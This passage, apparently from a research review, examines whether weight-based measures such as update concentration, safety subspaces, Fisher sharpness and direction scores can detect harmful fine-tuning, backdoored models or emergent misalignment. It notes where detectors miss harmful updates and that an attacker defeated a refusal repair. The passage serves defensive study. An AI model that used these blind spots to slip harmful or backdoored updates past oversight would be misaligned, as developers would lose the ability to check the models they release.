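On Qwen, Wikipedia, code and instructions gave nearly the same concentration. On SmolLM2 they differed by far more than a change of random seed would explain, but instructions fell between Wikipedia and code. The scrambled text gave the most concentrated update in both models, with 21% of SmolLM2's squared change in a single direction. Altaf has no explanation for this. One guess was that the model mainly learns to favour common words, but the strongest directions of the instruction and code updates also line up with word frequency. A detector that flagged the most concentrated update would have picked the scrambled-text run, which had almost nothing to learn.

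Altaf then tested preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. A control run used the same 10,000 pairs but swapped the better and worse answers in a random half of them. The properly trained model preferred the better answer in 65% of new pairs, while the control did so in 51%, which is about chance. The two updates had the same length and almost the same stable rank, at 5.3% and 5.5% of the maximum, so concentration did not distinguish the model that had learned the preferences from the one that had not.

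These controls concern alignment content. Altaf trained on no harmful data and didn't measure refusals, and the two models have at most half a billion weights each. Thirteen pairs of released models, with up to 8 billion weights, showed the same few strong directions and long tail, but their training differed in too many ways to isolate a cause. The results rule out treating concentration as a sign of alignment training, but they don't establish whether harmful updates have a distinctive shape.

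A further experiment shows why concentration alone can't identify harmful updates. Altaf took the update that turns the base version of Qwen3-0.6B into the released chat model and built a counterpart with the same singular values in every matrix but random directions. The base model solved 59.5% of GSM8K problems, the chat model 64.5%, and the base model with the counterpart added 5.8%. Every measure of concentration gives the two updates the same score, even though only the counterpart badly damaged the model.

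### Looking for directions that serve only safety

Some defences rely on particular directions rather than an overall shape. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Safe LoRA treats the difference between the aligned and unaligned weights as a safety subspace. Projecting updates onto that subspace makes sense if the subspace captures safety and little else.

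Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether harmful training is especially likely to move weights along the strongest directions of the alignment update. They fine-tuned models on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful examples, then kept only the part of each update along those directions or along the same number of random ones. The strongest directions held no more of either update's squared size than the random ones did.

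The part that did lie along them had a larger effect. The table uses scores from Ponkshe's team to show what share of the full fine-tune's effect remained when they kept a quarter of the directions.

| Model | Mathematics gain, strongest directions | Mathematics gain, random directions | Rise in harmfulness, strongest directions | Rise in harmfulness, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35% | 17% | 39% | 20% |
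| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 12% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

Ponkshe's team interpreted these results as symmetrical, meaning that the directions make any update more effective, whatever it teaches. This interpretation fits the two smallest models well. In the other three, the strongest directions beat random ones by 20 to 30 percentage points on harmfulness but by no more than 10 on mathematics, which would suggest a modest link with safety. However, the mathematics figures are rough. Qwen2.5-7B gained only seven points of accuracy from the full fine-tune, so a one-point difference in accuracy is 14% of the effect.

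In a second experiment, which resembled the problem a fine-tuning service faces, Ponkshe's team trained Llama-2-7B on data that was one-fifth harmful and four-fifths mathematical. The model's harmfulness rating rose from 1.74 to 3.08 on the five-point scale, and its mathematics accuracy rose from 20% to 30%. The team then removed the part of the update along the alignment directions, which were supposed to relate to safety. Harmfulness fell about as fast as it did when they removed random directions, but mathematics accuracy fell faster.

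The alignment update might not reveal a safety subspace even if one exists, so Ponkshe's team also compared updates with one another. For each update, they took the smallest set of directions that accounted for a chosen share of its squared size, then measured how much these sets overlapped between pairs of updates. If safety had its own subspace, the alignment and harmful updates should share it, since one builds refusals and the other removes them. But that pair did not have the largest overlap in any layer of any model, and the updates from mathematics and harmful training overlapped most.

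Part of that overlap may come from the experiment's design. The mathematics and harmful updates started from the same aligned model and used the same training settings, whereas the model's developer produced the alignment update by a different process. Ponkshe's team partly addressed this by doing their own safety training on the base models. In that test, the largest overlap was between safety and mathematics, again not between safety and harm.

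A more serious problem is that this kind of overlap ignores sign, so it is the same for an update and its exact reverse. Altaf ran into the same limitation when the strongest directions of instruction and code updates overlapped five to six times as much as random directions would, but the cosine between the whole updates was below 0.005. Fine-tunes of one model seem to use many of the same directions for unrelated purposes, and the large overlap between mathematics and harmful updates may reflect this reuse more than anything about safety.

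Ponkshe and colleagues tested only linear subspaces, and they accept that changing a model's internal state along a single direction can switch refusals on or off. They claim that no fixed set of weight directions has yet proved specific to safety. This matters for sharpness as well as concentration, because the Overlap Score of Springer and colleagues measures an update's movement along directions to which safe answers are sensitive, regardless of the update's shape. If useful behaviour is sensitive to the same directions, a good mathematics update could also get a high score.

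### Damage that moves when layers are frozen

Lee and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune six chat models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, on up to 100 harmful examples. They then ran each fine-tuned model and its original on the same text, and replaced the fine-tuned model's internal state with the original's at one layer at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, this had no effect at early layers but restored refusals from about layer 15 onwards.

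This suggests that the damage from the harmful update occurs in the first half of the network. Lee's team therefore froze the first 18 of the model's 32 layers and repeated the training. Refusals still fell from at least 92% to at most 1%, and the layer at which the original model's state restored refusals moved to 27 or 28. The team chose which layers to freeze in the other five models the same way, and those models also lost nearly all their refusals after training.

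Freezing did help somewhat. A second judge, which looked for unsafe content instead of refusal phrases, rated fewer answers unsafe in all six models. Some of these answers repeated the request and then said it was illegal. Freezing also helped when only five of 100 training examples were harmful. Llama refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests in that case, compared with at most 10% without freezing. With 15 harmful examples, it refused only 8% to 14%, even with the layers frozen.

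Changes in different parts of a model can cause the same loss of refusals, which matters for detectors that examine only part of it. The backdoor detector from Puertolas Merenciano's team, for example, examines a single layer. An index fitted to the layers that one harmful update changed could miss another update with the same effect.

### Removing the two strongest directions

Lee and colleagues' best evidence that strong directions matter comes from subtracting the update's two strongest directions from each matrix and keeping the rest. On Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, this returned refusals to between 76% and 100% wherever harmful training had removed them. Removing two random directions never raised refusals above 26%.

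The comparison favours the strongest directions because they also hold most of the update. In similar runs on Llama, the top two of 16 directions held about two-thirds of the squared size, while two random ones would hold an eighth on average. The repair also removed some of what the model had usefully learned. In nine runs with mostly harmless data, the smallest removal that restored refusals kept 98% of the improvement in the probability of the reference answers, but only 28% of the improvement in how closely the model's own answers matched them.

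All four successes came from short training that changed only the attention matrices. On Llama-3.1-8B, Lee's team also trained the feed-forward matrices and varied the number of passes over 100 harmful examples. The results below are averages over three seeds.

| Passes over the data | Participation ratio (maximum 16) | Squared size in the top two directions | Refusals after removing them |
|---|---|---|---|
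| 1 | 6.19 | 50% | 85% |
| 2 | 5.26 | 55% | 79% |
| 3 | 4.70 | 59% | 71% |
| 5 | 4.61 | 60% | 41% |
| 8 | 4.58 | 61% | 34% |

As training went on, the updates became more concentrated, so the repair removed a larger share of them, but it worked less well. This may be because the updates also grew longer. The average update was about three and a half times as long after eight passes as after one, so the part left after the repair was about three times as long, even though it was a smaller share of the total. Measures of concentration don't account for length. Between three passes and eight, the participation ratio barely changed, while the refusal rate after repair halved.

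Longer training and a wider choice of matrices are ordinary decisions that a developer might make for any task. An attacker who knew about the repair defeated it completely on the same model.

### A detector that looks for spread-out updates

If the repair sometimes fails, it would still be useful to predict when. Lee's team built a detector for this purpose, using the participation ratio divided by the LoRA rank. It flags high values, which indicate spread-out updates, because removing two directions should work on a concentrated update but not on a spread-out one. The backdoor detector from Puertolas Merenciano's team uses concentration as the sign of danger, so the two detectors would flag opposite kinds of update.

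Lee and colleagues set the threshold with 75 harmless fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B, three of which exceeded it. They then tried the detector on harmful fine-tunes of the same model, and it flagged three of the 14 on which the repair had failed. Ten of the 11 it missed were made without any attempt to evade the repair. The missed updates scored between 0.30 and 0.37, within the range of the harmless ones and well below the threshold of 0.546. The false-alarm rate of 4% may be too low, because it comes from the same fine-tunes that set the threshold, all but a few of which were trained on slices of Alpaca.

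The test concerned failed repairs, but another of Lee's experiments bears directly on harm. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples and changed only the proportion that was harmful. These are the averages of three runs at each proportion:

| Harmful share of the data | Participation ratio (maximum 16) | Squared size in the top two directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.81 | 65.6% |
| 5% | 3.71 | 66.0% |
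| 15% | 3.76 | 65.7% |
| 35% | 3.75 | 66.2% |
| 100% | 3.49 | 68.7% |

Harmful examples made no visible difference to the shape of the update when they made up 35% or less of the training data, although 5% was enough to remove nearly all of the model's refusals in Lee's tests of layer freezing. This is the most direct evidence for the sceptics. The purely harmful updates were slightly more concentrated than the harmless ones in all three runs, which fits the opposing view. But their participation ratio was only 8% lower, whereas it fell by 24% when Lee's team trained for three passes instead of one. A developer who didn't know how long a model had been trained couldn't interpret such a small difference.

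### Direction, and the special case of backdoors

Supporters of weight-based checks can accept all of this and still argue that an update's direction contains the information that its shape lacks. Altaf's preference experiment supports this argument. Two runs with correctly labelled preferences had a cosine of 0.084. The second run shared as few training pairs with the half-swapped control as with the first run, but its cosine with the control was 0.001. The signed comparison therefore revealed a difference that concentration had not, though one control run isn't enough to show how much of that difference came from the preferences themselves.

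Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, apply the idea to harmful training. They first make reference fine-tunes of the same base model, and average the harmful updates into μ_C and the harmless ones into μ_N. They then approximate an unknown update as

Δθ ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N,

with neither coefficient below zero, and score it by γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N). A score near 1 means that the update resembles the harmful references much more than the harmless ones.

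The strictest test used pairs of fine-tunes with the same harmful requests, harmless examples, order and random seed. One of each pair learned to comply with the harmful requests and the other to refuse them. Across four models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the direction score separated the two kinds with an average AUC of 0.988, compared with 0.681 for a set of statistics based on singular values. Those statistics did well only when at least half of the data were harmful, and because they include the update's length, that success may not be due to its shape. With 5% harmful data, the direction score still had an AUC of 0.998, while the singular-value statistics had 0.530.

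This strongly supports using direction to identify training on harmful data, which is a narrower purpose than detecting lost refusals. Bao and colleagues define harmful training by its data, and their harmless references include ordinary chat, mathematics and code, so a chat dataset that accidentally weakened refusals would count as harmless. Their score rose with attack success across 300 checkpoints, saved at five stages of 60 fine-tunes, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.93. Much of this correlation came from the difference between harmful and harmless training. Once they controlled for the type of data and the stage of training, the correlation was 0.52 for Llama, about 0.3 for Qwen and OLMo, and −0.18 for Mistral.

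Another possible reply is that backdoors and lost refusals are different problems. A backdoor ties one trigger to one response, which pushes training toward a single strong direction. Neither Altaf nor Lee's team trained a backdoored model, so their results don't refute a detector designed for backdoors. Bao's team found that the two kinds of harm also differ in direction. On models with a hidden trigger for toxic answers, the team's original score had an AUC of 0.232, so it usually rated backdoored models as less harmful than clean ones. Adding 24 backdoored reference updates for each base model raised the average AUC to 0.721, but it ranged from 0.990 on Qwen to 0.563 on OLMo, which is little better than guessing.

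## Does safe behaviour sit in a sharp or a flat place?

Two findings about aligned models seem to conflict. Random changes to the weights leave refusals intact over a wide range, which suggests that safe behaviour sits in a flat place, while Springer and colleagues argue that it depends on a few sharply curved directions. *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, by Peng and colleagues, calls the flat region it reports surprising, because fine-tuning breaks refusals so easily that a sharp place had also seemed plausible.

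Guo and colleagues measured both properties in one study. They conclude that refusals depend on few directions, that alignment training makes those directions much flatter, and that benign fine-tuning makes the end of the network sharp again.

### How Guo and colleagues measured curvature

Guo's team divided the model into blocks, one for each weight matrix in each layer, and calculated an empirical Fisher matrix for each block from the gradients of fixed answers. For safety they used 100 harmful prompts paired with refusals. For utility they used 100 questions from SciQ, a set of school-level science questions, paired with the correct answers. They drew three quantities from these matrices:

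- **Sharpness** is the largest eigenvalue of a block's Fisher matrix.
- **The top-k mass ratio**, R(k), is the sum of each block's k largest eigenvalues divided by the sum of its 64 largest, with both sums taken over all blocks.
- **Curvature drift** is the base-10 logarithm of a block's sharpness in a later model divided by its sharpness in an earlier one. A drift of 1 is a tenfold rise, and −2 is a hundredfold fall.

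Judging by the layer numbers, all the curvature results seem to come from Llama-3.1-8B. The mass ratios are for the baseline model, before Guo's team gave it extra safety training.

| Layer | Safety, R(1) | SciQ, R(1) | Safety, R(5) | SciQ, R(5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0.626 | 0.143 | 0.756 | 0.397 |
| 30 | 0.718 | 0.223 | 0.846 | 0.473 |
| 31 (last) | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0.555 | 0.365 |
| Whole model | 0.491 | 0.271 | 0.657 | 0.516 |

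Safety curvature is clearly more concentrated than utility curvature. This comparison is better evidence than the steep eigenvalue plots from Springer's team, which had no comparison with answers unrelated to safety. *SafeAnchor* (2026) also found a steep drop in the safety eigenvalues for LoRA adapter weights, but it used the same empirical Fisher matrix, which it acknowledged is biased.

The gap could still come from the wording of the answers. R(1) would be 1 if 100 answers had identical gradients, and 1/64, or about 0.016, if their gradients were perpendicular and equally long. Refusals tend to repeat the same phrases, whereas the answers to science questions differ, so refusals should have more similar gradients. Pairing harmless prompts with a single stock reply would show how much of the concentration comes from repetition.

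Guo's team then trained the model on about 10,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals, producing Align-10k. Safety sharpness fell about a hundredfold in most layers. After they fully fine-tuned Align-10k on 100 Alpaca examples, sharpness fell further in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in the last layer's "down" matrix, which writes the feed-forward block's result into the model's internal state. The same test on a model trained for SciQ gave only a 1.2-fold rise. These figures are averages over five repeated estimates of the Fisher matrix, so the error bars don't cover variation between fine-tunes.

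### How a region can be both sharp and flat

Much of the conflict disappears once we separate how concentrated the curvature is from how large it is. Suppose a model has one direction with a curvature of 49 and 51 directions with a curvature of 1, so the strongest direction holds 49% of the total. If alignment training divides every curvature by 100, that share stays at 49%, but the model is now flat in every direction. Guo's results are consistent with this combination but don't establish it, because the published mass ratios come from the baseline, not the aligned model.

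Random tests also barely detect a few sharp directions, because the noise is spread over billions of directions. Chen and colleagues showed with 99% confidence that, at a chosen noise level, more than 90% of random directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's refusals fully intact. This result is consistent with the worst-case direction they also found.

Timing also explains part of the disagreement. The safety basin describes a model before fine-tuning, whereas Guo's 11.2-fold rise in sharpness describes one afterwards. Even after that rise, the fine-tuned model may be flatter than the baseline. If the last layer's sharpness had first fallen a hundredfold, the rise would bring it back to only about a ninth of its original value. Yet the fine-tuned model answered 59.6% of harmful requests, compared with 6.2% for the baseline. If the fine-tuned model was indeed flatter, lower sharpness did not mean greater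 safety across these models.

A result from an earlier study looks like a direct contradiction of Guo's re-sharpening, but isn't. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, mapped the loss on harmful text around Llama-3-8B-Instruct before and after fine-tuning. They scored the change in curvature as

(1 − |correlation between the two curvature maps|) × 100%.

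The score was 1.46% for harmful text and 20.37% for general text, and they concluded that fine-tuning barely changes the geometry of safety. But correlation ignores scale, so the score would be zero even if fine-tuning multiplied the curvature by 11.2 at every point on the map. The maps also cover only two directions and measure the loss on harmful content, not on refusals.

### Flatter models did not reliably keep their refusals

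If alignment training makes refusals a hundred times less sensitive, the quadratic formula predicts that the same update will do a hundredth of the damage. An update would have to be ten times as large to do the same harm. In experiments relevant to this prediction, Guo's team fine-tuned each model on 100 benign examples. One aligned version, Align-256, was trained on only 256 safety examples. Both aligned versions started with an attack success rate of 0%.

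| Model and benign data | Baseline | Align-256 | Align-10k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 75.4% | 85.7% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 66.9% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 63.6% | 72.4% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Dolly | 73.6% | 79.6% | 67.8% |

Align-256 ended up less safe than the baseline in all four tests. Align-10k was safer than the baseline in three, but on Llama with Dolly data the improvement was only 2.4 percentage points. A hundredfold fall in sharpness should have given far more protection than this, so sharpness at the starting weights predicted poorly how much safety would survive fine-tuning. The three models' updates may have differed in length and direction, and the formula may not hold over the distance that fine-tuning moves the weights.

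### Sharpness can rise because refusals become less likely

Guo and colleagues interpret the rise in the last layer as a disruption of the route from recognising a harmful request to refusing it. The rise could also result from the model refusing less often, because their measure depends on the probability the model already assigns to the refusal text.

Suppose a model refuses with probability p and otherwise complies, and a weight shifts the log-odds of refusing. The gradient of log p with respect to this weight is 1 − p, so the empirical Fisher value, calculated from a fixed refusal, is (1 − p)². The true Fisher value, which averages over the model's own responses, is p(1 − p).

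| State of the model | Probability of refusing | Empirical Fisher | True Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before alignment training | 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| After alignment training | 99% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| After light fine-tuning | 96.65% | 0.00112 | 0.0324 |
| Refusals mostly lost | 10% | 0.81 | 0.09 |

The empirical value falls a hundredfold and then rises 11.2-fold, as in Guo's measurements, although the weight affects the log-odds in the same way throughout. The true value changes much less, falling ninefold and then rising 3.3-fold. In the last row, the two measures differ by a factor of nine. Kunstner and colleagues explain that the empirical version approaches the true one only if the model's probabilities match the distribution that produced the answers. Fine-tuning that makes refusals less likely worsens this match, so the empirical measure is less accurate at the second reading than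 at the first.

Guo's choice of prompts probably strengthens the effect. The 100 safety examples came from Align-10k, which the aligned model had been trained on for five epochs. Its loss on them was presumably very low, which alone would make the gradients small.

Switching to the true curvature would not remove the problem. Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, argues that networks trained with the standard loss look flat when they fit the data closely with large weights. In Granziol's image-recognition experiments, regularised networks were sharper but generalised better. Doubling all of a chat model's output scores produces a similar effect. The ranking of possible next tokens stays the same, so a model that always picks the likeliest token gives the same answers. In the two-choice example, however, doubling the scores raises the probability of refusing from 90% to 98.8% and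 cuts the empirical Fisher value about 17-fold.

The order of events also makes it hard to conclude that sharpness caused the damage. Fine-tuning took 25 steps, with 100 examples, batches of 20 and five passes. Guo's team measured sharpness only before the first step and after the last, when the model had already stopped refusing. High sharpness at the end could make the model more vulnerable to its next update, but it can't explain damage that came before it.

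The pattern across layers favours Guo's explanation. A larger error in the output would tend to increase gradients throughout the network, but sharpness fell in the middle layers and rose only near the end, so something about the late layers probably changed. The utility comparison is less helpful because accuracy on SciQ fell by only 13.5 percentage points, and smaller damage to the answers would by itself lead to a smaller rise in measured sharpness.

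Researchers could separate these explanations by sampling answers from the model to calculate the true Fisher matrix, and by saving checkpoints to see whether sharpness rises before refusals fall. A more direct test would be to restore the last layer's down-projection matrix to its values in the aligned model and count how many refusals return.

### Replacing the final layer's internal state

Guo and colleagues tried to establish a cause by activation patching, the kind of swap between models that Lee's team also used. They ran the aligned and fine-tuned models on the same harmful prompts and swapped the internal state at the position where the model predicts the first token of its answer. They then measured the refusal margin, which is the highest score among a list of refusal tokens minus the highest among a list of compliance tokens. The effect of a swap after layer ℓ is

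effect(ℓ) = (margin after the swap − fine-tuned margin) / (aligned margin − fine-tuned margin).

Swapping in the aligned model's state after the last layer restored 96.9% of the refusal margin. The reverse swap turned the aligned model's margin negative. Guo's team conclude that the final layer's computation is the main cause of the lost refusals.

The 96.9% figure is much weaker evidence than it looks. After the last layer, the model only rescales its internal state and converts it into token scores. The swapped state therefore already contains nearly everything the aligned model computed, including in its first 31 layers, so the swap would give almost the same result if the damage were in layer 3. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes the internal state at the last token as a full bottleneck for the computation at that position.

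Swaps at earlier layers are more informative. Their smaller effects suggest that the fine-tuned later layers can override a safe intermediate state. But Guo's team replaced the state at only one position, so later layers could still read the fine-tuned model's states for the rest of the prompt. After LoRA training on harmful examples, Lee and colleagues' swaps on the same base model restored refusals from about layer 15 onwards. The location of the damage evidently depends on the training and perhaps on how researchers make the swap.

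There is better evidence that fine-tuning leaves the model with some knowledge of when to refuse. Guo's team converted the internal state after each layer into token scores and found that the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers of the fine-tuned model, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher. Starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% for Align-10k and from 85.7% to 34.9% for Align-256. A refusal is the natural continuation of such a phrase whether or not the model retains that knowledge, so this result is weaker evidence than the first.

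### Benign data chosen to avoid conflict

A competing explanation is gradient conflict, in which some benign examples push the weights in ways that directly weaken refusals. Guo's team tested this by using two methods to select the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. The first ranked examples by how closely their gradients resembled a gradient from harmful training data, and the second used a published procedure for finding benign outliers. The table shows attack success after full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B.

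| Starting model | Random examples | Least conflict, gradient similarity | Least conflict, outlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| Align-256 | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| Align-10k | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Removing the most conflicting examples doesn't protect refusals, since attack success exceeded 52% in every case. But Guo's introduction goes too far in saying that low-conflict and random data cause comparable damage and that this rules out conflict as the main cause. The gradient-similarity method reduced attack success by 9 to 29 points, which fits better with the paper's later statement that conflict affects how severe the damage is. The paper also says that the outlier method follows the same overall trend, but for Align-10k that method gave a worse result than random selection.

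The least conflicting examples in Alpaca may still conflict somewhat, because every example in the ranking could be harmful to refusals. A gradient can also change over 25 steps. Springer's theory predicts that damage can begin with little overlap and grow as training bends towards sensitive directions. Guo's result is consistent with that theory, but also with the chosen examples having some harmful overlap from the start.

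### Broad misalignment can be flatter than narrow misalignment

So far sharpness has referred to the loss on refusals, but it can also be measured using the loss on the data that made a model harmful. Experiments on emergent misalignment, in which training on bad answers in one area makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas, show that a harmful model can sit in a flat region of this second loss.

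In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained a 48-layer chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. To get a model that gave bad advice only on medical questions, they added a penalty for changing the model's answers in other areas. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general test questions.

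They compared the broad and narrow solutions in three forms: LoRA updates of rank 1 and rank 32, and a single vector added to the model's internal state. The broad solution reached a lower loss on the bad medical advice with a shorter update. To test stability, they replaced each trained update x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + ε y,

where y is random noise perpendicular to x. At ε = 0.6, for example, the new update keeps 80% of x. The loss on bad advice rose faster for the narrow solution in all three forms. When the team removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow solution turned into the broad one.

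One of the researchers suggests that a narrow model has to recognise which questions are medical, and that the loss penalises occasional mistakes heavily. If a broad model always gives the bad answer a probability of 90%, its average loss is 0.11. If a narrow model gives it 95% on most questions but 1% on the one in twenty it fails to recognise as medical, its average loss is 0.28. This would explain why the broad solution has a lower loss, but the team hadn't yet tested the idea.

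The noise test doesn't measure curvature alone, because it also shrinks the useful part of each update. This may do more damage to narrow solutions, which generally worked best at a larger size. The penalty also held the narrow solution away from a minimum of the bad-advice loss, so its return to the broad solution was to be expected once the penalty was removed. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) gives some independent evidence that training usually reaches the broad solution. In that paper, changing the learning schedule did not lead to a meaningfully different solution, and misalignment mostly increased as the training loss fell.

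These results count against any general rule that harmful solutions are sharp. A developer who compared the broad and narrow models by their stability on the training data would prefer the broad one, which is the worse model. The results don't contradict Springer's claim, which is about how sensitive the original model's safe answers are to a change in the weights.

The same update could be sharp in Springer's sense and flat in Soligo's. Soligo's team found that the broad solution diverged about twice as far from the original chat model's answers as the narrow one did, on both general and medical questions. By the quadratic formula, if one update causes twice the divergence of another and is no longer than it, its direction must have at least twice the Fisher curvature. The formula may be inaccurate for such large changes in behaviour, but the pattern suggests that broad misalignment lies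 in a steep direction from the aligned model, at a point where the bad-advice loss is relatively flat.

Misalignment that is stable against noise can still be easy to undo. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found that a few aligned examples removed it almost immediately, then traced much of this effect to differences in response length. When lengths were matched, the models could still be misaligned and realigned repeatedly. Guo's team likewise needed only ten safety examples to bring attack success back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 benign ones, but they didn't test whether the repaired models also refused harmless requests.

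## Can the numbers be compared across models and training methods?

Guo and colleagues found the 11.2-fold rise by comparing one weight matrix before and after fine-tuning. A developer may also want to compare Llama with Qwen, or to apply a threshold from full fine-tuning to a LoRA adapter. Raw curvature is a poor basis for either, because two models that give identical answers can have very different curvatures.

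### The same function with different curvature

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, demonstrated the problem in networks built from rectified linear units, which pass positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying a unit's input by a positive constant c multiplies its output by c. Multiplying one layer's weights by c and dividing the next layer's by c therefore leaves every output of the network unchanged.

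Two positive weights, a and b, are enough to show the effect. Suppose the network's output is ab, the correct output is 1, and the loss is ½(ab − 1)². At any minimum ab = 1, and the Hessian is

H = [ b² 1 ; 1 a² ],

with eigenvalues 0 and a² + b². At a = b = 1 the sharpness is 2. At a = 10 and b = 0.1 it is 100.01, although the network computes the same function. Dinh and colleagues proved that almost any minimum of such a network has an equivalent one whose largest eigenvalue exceeds any chosen number. In deeper networks, many eigenvalues can grow at once, so counting the large ones doesn't solve the problem.

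The predicted damage from an update, ½ΔθᵀHΔθ, is the same in both versions of the network. Raising b by 1% of its value changes the output by 1% in both, and the predicted damage is 0.00005 in both. The update is ten times shorter in the second version, so its squared length is a hundred times smaller, which cancels the hundredfold increase in curvature along it. Directional curvature or the largest eigenvalue alone would differ between the two versions.

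However, rescaling can matter once training begins. With a = 10 and b = 0.1, the same output error produces a gradient for b ten times as large, and a plain gradient step on b moves the output a hundred times as far. Raw sharpness therefore still indicates how a model will respond to a given learning rate, though it doesn't describe the model's behaviour.

Rescaling can also change how concentrated an update is without changing the model's function. Multiplying the whole update by c leaves each singular value's share of the squared total unchanged, but many models multiply each channel of their internal state by a separate gain before it enters a weight matrix. Dividing one gain by 10 and multiplying the matching column of the matrix by 10 preserves the function. If an update to a two-by-two matrix has singular values of 1 and 1, one along each channel, this rescaling changes them to 10 and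 1, and the top share of the squared total rises from 50% to 99%.

### What normalisation repairs

Layer normalisation brings a model's internal state to a standard size, so multiplying the weights that feed directly into it by a positive constant c doesn't change the output or the loss. But it divides the curvature with respect to those weights by c², so a researcher can make the same model look as flat or as sharp as desired.

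*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) lists the other pairs of weights in a transformer where one can be multiplied by a constant and the other divided by it without changing the output. This works for the query and key matrices of an attention block, and for a normalisation gain and the matrix after it. It works approximately for the two matrices of an ordinary feed-forward block, and exactly for the "up" and "down" feed-forward matrices in Llama models. Multiplying the up matrix by 3.35 and dividing the down matrix by 3.35 would raise the down matrix's curvature 11.2-fold without changing the model's answers. Guo's 25 training steps are unlikely to have rescaled the matrices that much, so the before-and-after comparison is probably safe, but comparing the down matrices of Llama and Qwen would not be.

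Adaptive sharpness repairs the problem for all these exchanges by limiting each weight's movement in proportion to its size:

S(w) = max [L(w + δ) − L(w)], over all δ with ‖δ / |w|‖ ≤ ρ,

where the division is weight by weight and ρ sets the size of the test. For small ρ at a minimum, this amounts to multiplying each entry of the Hessian by the sizes of its two weights before taking the largest eigenvalue. In the example above, all four entries become 1, and the eigenvalue is 2 for every a and b with ab = 1.

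Larger output scores can make a model look flatter, and adaptive sharpness doesn't correct for this, so Andriushchenko's team also tested a version that divides the scores by their standard deviation. Other reparameterisations still change the result. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a measure that layer rescaling doesn't affect, but notes that non-linear reparameterisations still do. It also notes that measures with the same invariance can differ in how well they track generalisation.

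Andriushchenko and colleagues found that correcting for scale did not make sharpness a good predictor of test error. Among 56 image models trained from scratch, with error rates from 21.8% to 37.2%, the rank correlation between sharpness and test error was near zero or negative. Among 72 versions of the image model CLIP, the flatter ones did worse on unfamiliar kinds of images. They also tested 50 fine-tunes of BERT, an early language model, that differed only in random seed. The correlation never exceeded 0.04, although error rates on one harder test ranged from 45% to 95%. Sharpness often correlated with the learning rate instead.

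These results are from 2023 and concern generalisation, not refusals. They still give reason for caution about comparing sharpness across models, because the team compared only models with the same architecture and measured sharpness on the same data, and a comparison between Llama and Qwen lacks those controls.

### Choices in estimating the Fisher matrix

Two research groups can get different numbers from the same model, for instance if one uses the true Fisher matrix and the other uses the empirical one. The two differed ninefold in the earlier example of a model that had lost most of its refusals. Springer and colleagues use the true version in their theory and the empirical one in their experiments.

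Springer's and Guo's teams also work on one weight matrix at a time, which leaves out interactions between matrices. In the example with a = b = 1, raising a by 0.1 and lowering b by 0.1 barely changes the output. The full Hessian predicts no damage, but treating a and b separately predicts a loss of 0.01. If both weights rise by 0.1, the separate calculation still gives 0.01, while the full Hessian gives 0.02. Llama-3.1-8B has 224 large matrices in its 32 layers, so the sharpness of the whole model could in principle be up to 224 times that of its sharpest matrix. Springer's team also average the scores within each transformer block, which hides the generally higher scores of the query and key matrices.

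Random projection is a further source of variation, because a different random matrix gives a somewhat different score. For a finished update, researchers could avoid both the projection and the matrix-by-matrix approximation, because the damage formula requires only

ΔθᵀFΔθ = average over answers of (∇log p(y | x) · Δθ)².

For each answer, a program can compute the gradient, take its dot product with the update, and keep only that number. Adding up the contributions of all the matrices before squaring includes the interactions between them. With 100 answers, this takes 100 gradient computations, a fifth of the number in Guo's fine-tunes on 100 examples. Sampling the answers from the model instead of a dataset would give an estimate based on the true Fisher matrix, but generating them would take extra compute.

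Finding the eigenvalues takes more memory. The 100-by-100 table of dot products of the gradients, divided by 100, has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the full empirical Fisher matrix. But storing 100 gradients for a model with 8 billion weights takes 1.6 terabytes at two bytes per number, so working on one weight matrix at a time is still practical here.

The choice of safety examples affects the result as much as the formula does. Guo's 100 answers were all refusals, while Springer's 100 were labelled safe but may not all have been refusals. If one kind of harmful request makes up 1% of the requests of interest, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of that kind. Answer length also matters, because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens but training code often uses the average. For a 50-token answer, averaging makes the gradient 50 times smaller and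 its contribution to the Fisher matrix 2,500 times smaller.

### Critical sharpness

Kalra and colleagues avoid estimating a matrix altogether. They take the direction d in which the optimiser is about to move and look for the smallest learning rate at which the step would raise the loss. With η for the learning rate,

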